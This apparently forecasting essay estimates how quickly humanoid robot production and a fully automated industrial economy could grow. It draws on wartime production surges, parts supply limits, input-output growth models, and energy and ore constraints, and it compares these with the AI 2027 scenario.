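So far the humanoid trend has roughly held. The market research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). Counterpoint's third-quarter count was over 16,000, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). The rise from an average of 11,000 a quarter in the first half to 16,000 implies a doubling time of about eight months, which may be the start of a slowdown, though three quarters are too few to tell. Demand is also moving beyond research and marketing. Yicai's *机构：2026年第三季度全球人形机器人出货量超1.6万台* (2026) reports that robots serving the public directly in amusement parks, shops and similar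 places made up most of the third-quarter increase, though these places may want very different robots from factories.

Nobody knows the exact starting output. For the same half-year, ChinaTechNews also gives a rival firm's count of 19,100 and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of more than 30,000 from Chinese vendors alone. But if output doubles every nine months, starting from the highest figure instead of the lowest brings every later date forward by only about six months, and an error in the growth rate would shift those dates far more.

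### What past surges imply

Forecasters can estimate the effect of a breakthrough by looking at other industries that faced a demand shock, meaning a sudden, large rise in demand. They call this the outside view. Denain and Rivière compared yearly production growth before and after several such shocks. The last column shows growth after the shock divided by growth before it.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Acceleration |
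|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25x | 2.8x | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57x | 4.47x | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32x | 1.91x | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1x | 4.65x | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11x | 1.32x | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1x | 1.7x | 1.7 |

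They use a range of 1.4 to 2.2 for the most comparable cases, which excludes rubber at one end and drones at the other. The drone figure is surprisingly low, given that makers who began in artisan workshops reached more than two million drones a year.

To apply the range to humanoids, Denain and Rivière suppose that the shock comes at the end of 2027, when output has reached about 200,000 a year and its doubling time has lengthened to nine months. That starting point still looks reasonable. Shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were at an annual rate of 64,000, and doubling every nine months would bring that rate to about 230,000 by the end of 2027.

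A nine-month doubling time means 2.5-fold growth a year. With the historical accelerations, output grows between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold a year, or 44-fold to 170-fold over three years. That gives roughly 9 to 34 million humanoids a year at the end of 2030, close to the published range of 10 to 30 million.

Much of this result comes from the growth rate before the shock, the least reliable input. If humanoid growth had already slowed to a doubling every 18 months, the same accelerations would give only about 2 to 8.5 million.

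Robot production could rise faster or slower than the wartime record suggests. A robot that could replace manual workers would be worth far more than anything in the table, so manufacturers would have more capital and stronger reasons to clear every obstacle. But a wartime government can order whole industries to switch production, which no investor can do. Synthetic rubber may be the closest parallel, because that industry also started from almost nothing. It took four years to build, even with massive government funding and wartime urgency.

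### Factories, workers and parts

The inside-view estimate is based on what robot production would physically require, beginning with buildings. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China would take 6 to 9 months to build if funding were unlimited, compared with two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant takes 6 to 10 months. Until the first new plants open, output can't rise far above its previous trend.

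The estimate of how many plants are needed starts from RoboFab, Agility's 70,000-square-foot humanoid factory, which has a target of 10,000 robots a year. Discounting that to 6,000 gives about 0.09 robots per square foot per year. At that rate, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. RoboFab makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, so the estimate depends on a target that nobody has met. But the figure is believable, because car plants make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot per year.

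The staffing estimate is less certain. Denain and Rivière estimate 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 factory staff, by analogy with battery and car plants. Agility plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab, and at that ratio the 110 million square feet would need nearly 800,000 staff. Economies of scale should reduce that number, though nobody knows by how much. A country with China's industrial workforce could probably find even 800,000 workers.

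Most parts aren't an obstacle. The world makes seven billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. The tightest limit is on precision reducers, the gearboxes that sit between a motor and a joint and trade the motor's speed for enough force to lift a limb. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40. The fairly basic design in Epoch's parts list needs six planetary reducers, for heavily loaded joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal ones, for joints such as the elbows. Manufacturers make about 3 million of the first kind and 2 million of the second each year:

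3 million planetary reducers ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

2 million cycloidal reducers ÷ 4 = 500,000 humanoids a year

Both results assume that robot makers buy the entire world supply, so the actual limit is lower. Even so, 500,000 is about 30 times 2025 output, or five doublings. Reaching 10 million takes log₂(10,000,000 ÷ 16,000), or about 9.3 doublings. That would take until early 2030 if each doubling took six months, or until mid-2032 if each took nine. Several other parts would run short before then.

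| Part | Humanoids a year that present supply allows | Expansion needed for 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary and cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 20x |
| Strain wave reducers (wrists, fingers) | 1 million | 10x |
| Torque sensors and precise position sensors | 1.25 million | 8x |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 7x |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 2.2x |

For parts other than reducers, public data are scarce, and the true supply is probably higher than those data suggest. Reducer makers can also expand. Reducers need micrometre precision, but making them doesn't require a clean room, and Chinese manufacturers are investing heavily and accepting low margins. Denain and Rivière treat a doubling of reducer output by 2028 and a quadrupling by 2030 as a reasonable minimum. They think a demand shock could raise output 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids.

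This estimate could be too high if robots need complex hands. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators (motorised joints) in each hand. If the industry copied this design, each robot could need three times as many reducers, and the same supply would be enough for only 1.7 to 5 million humanoids. Warehouse work and light manufacturing may not require such hands, and good software has often made up for the limits of simple grippers.

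Putting the constraints together gives these annual production rates for the end of 2030, three years after the shock.

| | Clearly achievable | Plausible with a fast expansion | At or beyond the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

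The humanoid figures are lower than the outside-view estimate because companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity. If output kept doubling every nine months that year, it would reach about 500,000, which is also the current limit set by reducers. It would then have to grow 3-fold to 4.5-fold a year to reach 5 to 10 million. American tank makers managed 4.5-fold growth during the war, so the "plausible" range already assumes growth close to the fastest on record.

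### A billion robots from car factories

In 2025, Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* had reached a figure about a hundred times larger, based on the total weight of cars produced each year. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, which at 1,500 kg each weigh 135 billion kg. A humanoid weighs about 80 kg, so the same weight would make 1.7 billion robots. Assuming the conversion is 50% efficient, that gives roughly a billion robots a year, a rate Todd thought production could reach in perhaps under five years.

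Todd expected enough demand for the robots. If each doubling of production cuts costs by 20%, as happened with solar panels, a thousandfold increase brings a $100,000 robot down to about $10,000. Running it would eventually cost less than a dollar an hour. Todd also gave a slower case in which no car plants are converted and production doubles every year, as Tesla's car output did in many years. Going from 10,000 robots to a billion would then take 17 years.

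Weight is a poor measure of how hard something is to make. A billion humanoids with six planetary reducers each would need 6 billion reducers, 2,000 times current output. In the forum discussion of *How quickly could robots scale up*, one commenter pointed out that humanoids have far more motors and joints than cars and need more machine time. Todd mentioned another suggestion that a billion robots a year would take ten times the world's lithium production, but he defended the calculation as an order-of-magnitude estimate because converting only half the car plants would still produce half a billion robots a year.

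The five-year schedule is harder to defend. Going from 10,000 robots to a billion in five years requires tenfold growth every year, and Todd conceded in the discussion that wartime industry hadn't quite managed this. If production grew 2.8-fold a year, as American fighter production did, it would take about 11 years. The billion is more plausible as a rough estimate of how many robots could eventually be built from the car industry's materials.

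Annual output also differs from the number of robots at work. Todd assumed that a robot working around the clock would last three years, so production of 10 million a year could sustain a fleet of at most 30 million. Even three years may be optimistic. One commenter calculated that a car driven 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in that time, and would probably go through two engines and three transmissions, if it could be kept running at all.

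### What *AI 2027* assumes

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain starts buying car factories in February 2028. American plants build about a million cars a month, and Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that converting 10% of them might yield 100,000 robots a month, one for each car no longer built. Production is due to reach a million robots a month by mid-2028. In the race ending, it reaches that rate by the end of 2028.

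The million robots a month include every kind of new robot, including self-driving vehicles and assembly-line equipment, and many of them can't move around. The world already makes more than 12 million drones a year. If half of the scenario's robots were humanoids, production would be 6 million humanoids a year, which is within the range that Denain and Rivière consider plausible for the end of 2030. The scenario reaches that rate about two years earlier, after a build-up of roughly one year instead of the three in their estimate.

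The step from 100,000 robots a month to a million is harder to explain. At one robot per car, it would take the entire American car industry. But at nine robots per car, the rate implied by Todd's weights, the same 10% of capacity could supply about 940,000 a month. Astral Codex Ten does refer readers to Todd for the robot numbers. If the scenario relies on this conversion rate, it also fails to account for the precision parts, because the rate is based only on weight.

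The schedule is based on US industry's conversion to war production in the Second World War. Willow Run, a bomber factory that Ford built for the US government, was producing a bomber an hour three years after the original request. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025, Alexander called the wartime conversion "kind of a comedy of errors" and guessed that superintelligences could do it three times as fast, in about a year. The scenario's notes give a speed-up of about five times, which would cut three years to seven months, closer to the slowdown ending's timetable.

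The host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that humanoids are much more sophisticated than wartime bombers. Alexander replied that modern car factories are also much more sophisticated than the bomber factories were. Patel guessed that robots wouldn't be able to keep industry running without people until about 2040, even if superintelligence arrived in early 2028. Kokotajlo summarised the disagreement as whether the transition would take ten years or one.

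Kokotajlo and colleagues also expected robot production in their scenario to have a head start, because several technology companies, including Tesla, would have produced large fleets of robots and built the factories to make them by 2027. In July 2026 Tesla was still installing its first production lines for the Optimus robot and gave investors no output figure, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). Elon Musk called Optimus the hardest product to scale that the company had ever made.

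China does have such fleets. Chinese companies made more than 97% of the humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026 (TechNode, *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments*, 2026). The largest, AgiBot, had built 20,000 humanoids by September (Global Times, *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026). Parts suppliers also cluster around the Chinese factories, so an American company that began converting car plants in 2028 would have to buy from a rival's supply chain or build its own.

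### How much superintelligence could speed up the work

The two forecasts differ mainly over who runs the build-up. Denain and Rivière assume ordinary human engineers, managers and workers. They leave out robots that build more robots because they expect that feedback to begin only after the first few waves of production, though it matters greatly for long-run growth. Todd also saw little early benefit from robot workers, because there are plenty of human ones. Superintelligent management therefore accounts for nearly all of the gap between the forecasts for the first several million robots.

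In *AI 2027*, the superintelligences watch workers through cameras and tell them where to install each piece, while other copies stay on the phone to every supplier. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Alexander compared this with Musk at SpaceX, who could chase up only a few of a rocket's parts himself. If a rocket has 10,000 parts in its supply chain, a separate copy of the AI could work full-time on each. The scenario also cites, with "a massive grain of salt", a remark by Nvidia's chief executive that Musk had built a giant data centre in about a tenth of the usual time.

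Todd guessed that superintelligence could make the build-up 2 to 10 times faster than anything in history. A factor of three would cut Denain and Rivière's three years to the scenario's one. But applying a single factor assumes that every step speeds up equally. Suppose half of the three years is spent on steps that better management can't shorten, such as waiting for scarce machine tools. Making everything else five times faster would then cut the total to about 22 months, and even a superintelligence couldn't bring it below 18.

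The scenario's one-year timeline seems possible for converting factories, since human managers can already refit a car plant in 6 to 10 months, but very ambitious for parts suppliers. Building six million humanoids a year would take 36 million planetary reducers, 12 times what the world makes now. Denain and Rivière consider an expansion of that size plausible over three years, but the scenario needs it in one. Superintelligent AIs might design robots that need fewer precision parts, and Kokotajlo and colleagues do imagine new designs that are cheaper to produce, but these would need new tooling and testing.

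### Whether cognitive AI can run a robot

All these estimates start from the point when robots become good enough for most manual work. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that this will happen at about the same time as artificial general intelligence. Binder reasons that an AI that can do every remote job, including animation and mechanical engineering, must have spatial reasoning, real-time control, physical prediction and the ability to keep learning, and that these skills are enough to operate a machine.

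Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, thinks the hardware is already good enough and that machines have lacked a controller that can see and think. Industrial arms have exceeded human precision and strength for over half a century. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later used them to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

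Customers would then have a strong financial reason to buy, because a $30,000 robot that replaces a worker costing $30 an hour pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks of round-the-clock work. Binder expects production to reach tens of millions of robots within a few years, without assuming superintelligence or any new technology. That is more than Denain and Rivière think likely for humanoids, but Binder's total includes robotic arms, excavators and other machines.

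The argument is strong on hardware. In the discussion of Todd's estimate, *How quickly could robots scale up*, one commenter described a remote-controlled robot that students built from about $30,000 of parts. With a person at the controls, it could make coffee, do the laundry and cook a meal. But that person had a lifetime of practice at handling objects, which an AI that has learned mostly from text and screens lacks.

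The argument also depends heavily on the AI being able to do "every remote job". Most scenarios base their dates on when AI research is automated, and an AI could automate AI research without being able to control anything in real time. A forecaster therefore can't use the argument to predict useful robots in that same year, unless the automated researchers quickly solve robot control as well.

Many problems in robotics remained unsolved in early 2026. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey of robot abilities, found robots delivering food and picking warehouse items commercially. At Amazon, a robotic arm handled both books and bags of sweets at close to human speed. Assembly was much further behind. In the best attempt at assembling IKEA furniture, the robot could position one type of plank, while a person did all the screwing. A robot that could turn a key in a lock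 took about five times as long as a person. Its developer's robots succeeded about 52% of the time across a set of similar challenges.

Slowness matters less than it might seem, since a robot can work 20 hours a day. The main bottleneck was transfer, the survey's term for the ability to handle new objects, places and tasks without extensive retraining. Most demonstrations showed robots doing tasks they had trained for in familiar settings. But one company's robots could fold laundry and tidy up in homes they had never seen, and the Chinese battery maker CATL claimed 99% reliability at human speed for humanoids that plug flexible cables into battery packs. Building more robots will require a lot of similar work.

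The survey dates from February 2026, and robots have been put to more uses since. *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics* (Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki, 2026) reports that Unitree's G1 humanoids had begun to enter viable deployments by June. Transfer is also largely a software problem, and automated researchers should help most with software. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that superintelligences would still need real-world practice, but much less than human roboticists do, because they would have excellent simulations.

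Better software would help less with worn joints, repairs and safety approval. In the Asterisk discussion that includes the estimate of 10 to 20 years from prototype to mass robot labour, one participant gave the example of self-driving cars. Waymo's technology basically works, but the company will need years to build enough cars and win regulators' approval before most taxis are driverless. The robot maker AgiBot told Global Times that building a working prototype, designing for mass production, and setting up supply chains, quality control and maintenance are "entirely separate challenges".

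A cautious forecaster could add a lag between AI mastering cognitive work and robots becoming dependable, and vary it separately from the production estimate. If AI masters cognitive work at the end of 2027 and useful robots follow at once, production reaches 5 to 10 million humanoids a year around the end of 2030 under human managers, or around the end of 2028 if superintelligence makes the build-up three times faster. If robots need another three years to become dependable, those dates move to 2033 and 2031, or a little earlier if manufacturers keep expanding in the meantime. Three years is only an illustration, but a lag that long would change the date by more than the roughly two years by which superintelligent management shortens the build-up.

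## Calculating how fast an automated industrial economy can grow

Robots need factories, and factories need steel, machine tools and electricity. Once robots can mine, smelt and build as well as assemble, they can expand the supply of all of these, and of robots, without any more human workers. This feedback loop is called the industrial explosion, and its speed depends on how long an industrial economy takes to make a copy of itself. The most detailed estimate comes from Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) and its sequels. Binder assumes that AI and robots can do every job but that American production methods otherwise stay the same.

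### From one machine to 398 industries

A simple model economy contains only machines that make more machines. Each machine produces 0.7 of a new machine a year, and a tenth of the stock wears out annually. If the owners put all the new machines to work, the stock grows at a rate of 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 a year and doubles in about 14 months. This growth requires no workers, whereas in today's economy extra factories would soon run out of staff, so there is little point in building them. Binder notes that people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most investment only replaces worn-out capital.

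Adding a second good shows why the real estimate needs so much data. Suppose it takes 50 cents' worth of steel to make a dollar's worth of machines. For each dollar of yearly output, a machine factory needs 50 cents' worth of machines and a steelworks needs $1.50 worth. Producing a dollar's worth of machines a year then takes 0.50 + (0.5 × 1.50) = $1.25 of capital, most of it in the steelworks. Each dollar of capital yields 80 cents a year, and if 10 cents of it wears out each year, the economy grows at a rate of 0.7 a year. Counting only the machine factory's capital would give a rate of 2 − 0.1 = 1.9, or a doubling about every four months.

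Economists can do this calculation for an entire economy using input-output tables. Wassily Leontief developed the tables in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used them to project American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. Every five years the Census Bureau asks businesses what they buy and from whom, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis assembles the answers into the tables. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, records the electricity, ore and machining it uses. The tables take years to compile, so the latest detailed set covers 2017.

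For many industries, the balance between what the economy makes and where it goes is

x = Ax + Dx + B(dx/dt) + c

Here *x* lists each industry's yearly output. The matrix *A* gives the goods that each industry uses up per dollar of output, such as the steel in a car. *D* gives the goods that replace worn-out capital, and *B* the capital an industry must hold per dollar of yearly output, so B(dx/dt) is the new capital needed for growth. Households consume *c*. If they consume nothing and every industry grows at the same rate *g*, the equation becomes

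(I − A − D)x = gBx

where *I* is the identity matrix. The left side is what remains after industry has covered its inputs and repairs, and the right side is the new capital that growth at rate *g* requires. In the one-good economy, A is 0, B is 1/0.7 and D is 0.1/0.7, which again gives 0.6.

Many growth rates can solve this equation, but only one gives every industry a positive output. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, a standard result about matrices without negative entries, guarantees this. That rate is the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest at which the economy can keep growing if it reinvests everything. John von Neumann worked out the theory behind it.

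The solution also gives the mix of industries that achieves this rate. Machinery rises from 1.1% of American output to 17%, construction from 4.7% to about 20%, and primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. Robot manufacturing takes up only 1.4%, and data centres 0.5%.

Binder filled in *B* using government records of each industry's equipment and buildings, worth about $27 trillion, plus about $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and power utilities. Equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value each year and buildings 2–4%. The results don't depend much on using American data. A cruder version for 18 rich countries gave rates from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, leaving out Ireland and Britain, whose figures look distorted. The rate for the United States was 0.54, compared with 0.61 using the detailed tables. China, which makes nearly all the world's humanoid robots, isn't among the 18.

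### Growth rates with each cost added

Each row of this table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. The figures are annual growth rates, with doubling times in brackets.

| Assumption added | Current hours | Wartime hours | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.85 (0.8 years) | 1.38 (0.5 years) |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.79 (0.9 years) | 1.26 (0.6 years) |
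| Mining and energy need more capital | 0.51 (1.4 years) | 0.70 (1.0 years) | 1.20 (0.6 years) |
| New capital takes time to install | 0.45 (1.5 years) | 0.59 (1.2 years) | 0.95 (0.7 years) |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 (3.0 years) | 0.32 (2.2 years) | 0.57 (1.2 years) |

"Wartime hours" means that every plant has staff around the clock but still stops for maintenance, tool changes and cooling. The last column is for plants that never stop. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the two. The table leaves out the faster wear from running machines harder, but including it would lower the wartime rate by only about 0.025.

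Replacing workers is cheap on Binder's central assumptions. A $30,000 robot body operating around the clock does the work of about four people. The AI that controls it runs in a data centre, where a server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the building and power supply. If matching a human brain takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, one server can replace about 130 workers who each put in 2,000 hours a year. At $70,000 a year per worker, the server pays for itself in under three weeks.

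The plausible range for the brain estimate spans four orders of magnitude. In a pessimistic case, Binder makes both robots and computing ten times as expensive, and the growth rate at wartime hours falls from 0.79 to 0.46. Binder later wrote in AI Frontiers that a tenfold increase wouldn't affect growth significantly, but this one lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18. Computing could also cost 100 times the central estimate, a case the table doesn't cover. That would probably be temporary, because the cost of running AI at a given level of ability has been falling fast.

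Chips could limit growth more than the model estimates. The capital records cover only about 70 broad industries, so the model assigns a chip factory, one of the most expensive kinds of plant, the average capital needs of the electronics industry. Binder doubts that chips would hold back growth, because they make up a small share of the capital required, but he told commenters that he hadn't investigated the question in detail.

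Construction time matters more in a fast-growing economy than in a slow one. If new machines in the one-good economy take half a year to start working, the machines that enter service today came from the smaller stock of six months ago. The growth rate then solves

g = 0.7e^(−0.5g) − 0.1

which gives 0.46 instead of 0.6. With a wait of two years it drops to 0.29. The table assumes an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Materials arrive gradually during construction, so a six-month average wait corresponds to a factory that takes about a year to build. Most factories take one to two years and the fastest large ones about six months, so the assumption doesn't require any unusual feats of construction.

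Consumption makes the largest difference. The last row uses a standard economic formula, named after Frank Ramsey, for how fast an economy grows if its members weigh consumption now against more consumption later:

actual growth = (maximum growth − ρ) ÷ η

Here ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer. The published rates fit a ρ of 0.1 and an η of 1.5. At wartime hours, growth is then (0.59 − 0.1) ÷ 1.5, or about 0.33 a year. Estimates of η range from about 1 to 2. An η of 2 would lower growth to about 0.25 a year and lengthen the doubling time to 2.8 years.

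Binder's essay gives a simpler figure, a doubling every 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. With full reinvestment, that implies a rate of 0.83, which is between the 0.59 and 0.95 in the table's fourth row. The two results are therefore consistent if robots keep factories running longer than wartime crews would.

All these rates are conditional on full automation. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, accepts that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible, but thinks they "say very little about its likelihood". Binder describes economists' forecasts of slow growth as implicit predictions that full automation won't happen. This seems too strong, because people could automate everything and then consume most of the output or limit construction. The input-output method can't show how likely either choice is, but anyone who accepts full automation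 and still expects 3% growth needs to say what uses up the rest of the output.

### Oil, electricity and ore

For growth to continue at a constant rate, the millionth factory must yield as much as the first. *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), traces earlier projections of explosive growth to this assumption. It defines what economists call the AK model, in which output is a fixed multiple *A* of the capital stock *K*. In older theories, additional capital yields less and less because a fixed workforce can use only so many machines. Full automation removes that limit, but returns can still fall because mines and oil fields don't multiply along with the factories.

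Oil would run short first. The world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and could recover about another 1,500 billion. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that building today's capital stock took roughly 500 billion of the barrels extracted so far. Doubling that stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including the fuel burned along the way. Multiplying it by five would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion, which is more than is left. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size. Coal would last far longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

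A fast-growing economy would therefore have to switch to other sources of electricity within two or three doublings. These are the growth rates at wartime hours, including robot and computing costs but not construction delays.

| Energy source | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at present costs | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas five times as capital-intensive | 0.58 | 14 months |
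| Nuclear at projected 2030 costs | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar with four hours of batteries at projected 2030 costs | 0.45 | 18 months |
| Solar with four hours of batteries at 2023 costs | 0.37 | 22 months |

The energy allowance in the main results looks too small compared with these figures. It is meant to cover poorer ores and the replacement of fossil fuels, but it lowers the growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.70, while switching to nuclear or to solar with batteries lowers it to 0.50 or less. If construction delays reduced a solar economy's growth by the same proportion as in the main results, its growth rate would be about 0.38. The economy would then double in 1.8 years with full reinvestment, and in nearly four years once people consumed part of the output.

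Four hours of battery storage isn't enough to make solar power reliable either, as Binder has acknowledged. But a real grid would mix several sources, and solar without storage reaches 0.68 at projected 2030 costs. An economy could run some of its heavy industry only when the sun shines, though expensive machines would then sit idle for the rest of the day. A forecaster who expects growth to last beyond the first few doublings should probably use a doubling time nearer two years than one, unless energy technology also improves.

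Metals are less of a problem. The amount of rock that miners have to process per tonne of metal is inversely proportional to the ore grade, so halving the grade doubles the work. Copper ore has fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to about 0.5% today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the capital stock would mean mining about as much copper as has been mined so far. The grade would then fall to about 0.37%, and copper mining would need 1.4 times as much capital per tonne as today. For an economy ten times today's size, the grade would be about 0.15%, and mining would need 3.3 times as much capital per tonne.

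Once ore grades fall to about 0.1%, copper stops forming separate mineral grains. Its atoms are locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Manufacturers could switch much of their wiring to aluminium long before that. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current, but weighs half as much. Iron, the main metal in a machine-building economy, is abundant at good grades. Overall, Binder estimates that poorer metal ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02.

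### Who would want the output

An economy can double several times while making almost no consumer goods, so the number of cars that drivers will buy need not limit its growth during that time. In the fastest-growing economy, nearly all output goes to other producers. Steelworks sell to machine makers, who sell to builders of steelworks. Binder's calculation makes the extreme assumption that nobody consumes anything. The arithmetic works, but it is unclear why anyone would pay for this growth.

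Private investors would pay for this growth if they expected customers later. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, before counting things that only cheap labour would make affordable, like custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care. Tenfold growth is 3.3 doublings, or about seven years at the 2.2-year doubling time. Unmet demand is therefore large enough for the first decade of an industrial explosion, but most of it comes from people who have little money now and would lose their wages to automation. Whether they could buy anything would depend on who owned the robots and how governments shared out the income.

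Competition could sustain reinvestment even after people had all the goods they wanted. If two countries start with economies of equal size that could each grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first will have more than twice the other's output after two years. Each country would therefore have a reason to keep reinvesting, especially if it feared the other's army. This makes a high rate of reinvestment more likely, but much of the resulting growth might never make anyone better off.

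Binder doesn't convert physical output into GDP, because prices would change too much for the comparison to be meaningful. Machine-made goods would become very cheap, so an economy that produced twice as many of them wouldn't necessarily record twice the GDP. A scenario that expresses growth in terms of GDP also relies on assumptions about prices that the input-output tables provide no evidence for.

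### From today's economy to maximum growth

The Von Neumann rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has too many shops and offices and too few machine-tool plants. A simple formula can roughly estimate how long it would take to reach the right mix.

Suppose that investors put a fixed share *s* of present GDP, *Y*, into a fully automated sector each year, and that the sector reinvests everything it makes. Its capital *K* then grows as

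dK/dt = gK + sY

Starting from nothing, the sector has capital of (sY/g)(e^(gt) − 1) after *t* years. The economy's total output has doubled when the automated sector produces as much as the old economy does. That takes capital of kY, where *k* is the capital needed per dollar of yearly output. Setting the two equal gives

t = (1/g) ln(1 + gk/s)

The United States invests about 13% of GDP in physical capital, and its capital stock is worth roughly three years of output. With *g* at 0.6, the formula gives 4.5 years. If investors put in only 0.1% of GDP, it gives 12.5 years. Binder's own figures are about five and twelve years. The investment share has little effect because it is inside the logarithm, so halving it adds only about one doubling time, or 14 months.

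A *k* of 3 is inconsistent with a growth rate of 0.6, because capital that yields a third of its value each year can't grow by 60% a year. Today's ratio of capital to output is this high partly because it includes housing, which the automated sector wouldn't build. A sector that grows at 0.6 by reinvesting its net output must have about 1/0.6, or 1.7, dollars of capital per dollar of that output. With this value the first doubling takes 3.6 years, so the published estimate is too slow.

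The fuller version of the transition model follows 71 industries, each limited by its own equipment and by what its suppliers can deliver. It solves for the fastest path to the maximum-growth mix that keeps household consumption at its current level. Machinery and primary metals double within months because they make up so little of today's economy that redirecting a small part of national investment is enough.

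Electricity grows the slowest of the essential industries. It is already a large part of the economy, so there is less spare investment to redirect to it relative to its size, and power stations need a lot of capital relative to their output. Because every other industry depends on energy, electricity is probably the best single measure of the whole economy's growth. With wartime working hours and no construction delays, the electricity industry doubles in 2.4 years. A realistic average delay of four to six months lengthens that to about four years, and lower savings can add up to another year.

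| Doubling of electricity output | Current hours, no delays | Wartime hours, no delays | Wartime hours, half-year delay, half of output saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.3 years | 2.4 years | 4.3 years |
| Second | 1.9 years later | 1.4 years later | 2.3 years later |

Saving more than about 70% of output hardly speeds up growth, because the machinery and construction industries can't expand any faster. Dismantling existing buildings and equipment for their parts would save a few months at most, because most of that capital is either in use or made up of things like houses, which don't help make steel.

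These delays push back a scenario's later dates considerably. A forecaster who assumed a doubling every 1.2 years from the first day of full automation would expect the economy to be 18 times as large after five years. In the last column of the table, electricity output would be only about two and a half times as large after the same period. If full automation arrived at the end of 2028, output would first double in early 2033 and double again in mid-2035.

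Even that start date may be optimistic, because the model begins with automation that already works well in every industry and leaves out the time needed to build the first robot factories and their parts suppliers. But an economy that had spent several years building data centres and early robots would already be partway to the mix it needs.

### Redesigning production

Today's production methods suit an economy with expensive labour and low interest rates. In a robot economy, labour would cost about 8% of today's wages and capital would be scarce. A later instalment of Binder's series estimates how much faster the economy could grow if it adapted its methods to these conditions, without inventing anything new.

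The best-supported saving comes from removing what exists only for people. A mining company with no human staff doesn't need offices, payroll departments or driver's cabs. This raises growth at wartime hours from 0.68 to 0.88, with construction delays at the shortest durations that builders have already achieved. (The 0.68 is higher than the 0.59 in the main results because it uses more detailed delays and leaves out the depletion of resources.)

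Three other changes bring the rate to about 1.28, a doubling every six and a half months. Average plants could copy some of the best plants' practices, factories could use more robot labour and less specialised machinery, and equipment could be built more cheaply to wear out sooner. In an economy that doubles every year, a machine designed to last 30 years would be a negligible part of the capital stock for most of its life, so its durability is largely wasted.

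Older production methods could also speed up growth. The maximum growth rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947 because companies replaced workers with expensive machines. This raised output per worker, but also the capital needed per tonne of steel. If robots are cheap, a mill laid out like one from 1947 may be the better investment. The rate rises to between 1.7 and 1.8 per year when the model can use methods from any of five different years in the 97 industries where a comparison makes sense. Binder's overall range is 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

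These gains deserve less confidence than the original calculation. Binder took the limits on how flimsy each type of equipment could be from estimates by the AI model Claude that were not based on measurements. Binder also extrapolated the effect of cheap labour from studies of small wage changes to a fall of more than 90%. Consumption would also slow this faster economy. Under the same savings formula as before, its growth rate would fall from 1.28 to about 0.8, so it would double every ten or eleven months.

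### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar go further in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which follows the process from human workers directed by AI to machines built at the scale of atoms. They present it as a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods.

| Stage | Estimated speed | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI directs human workers | Output rises about tenfold | Differences between average and top workers and firms |
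| Robot factories run themselves | A doubling about once a year | The output of factories relative to their cost; the time in which a robot pays for itself |
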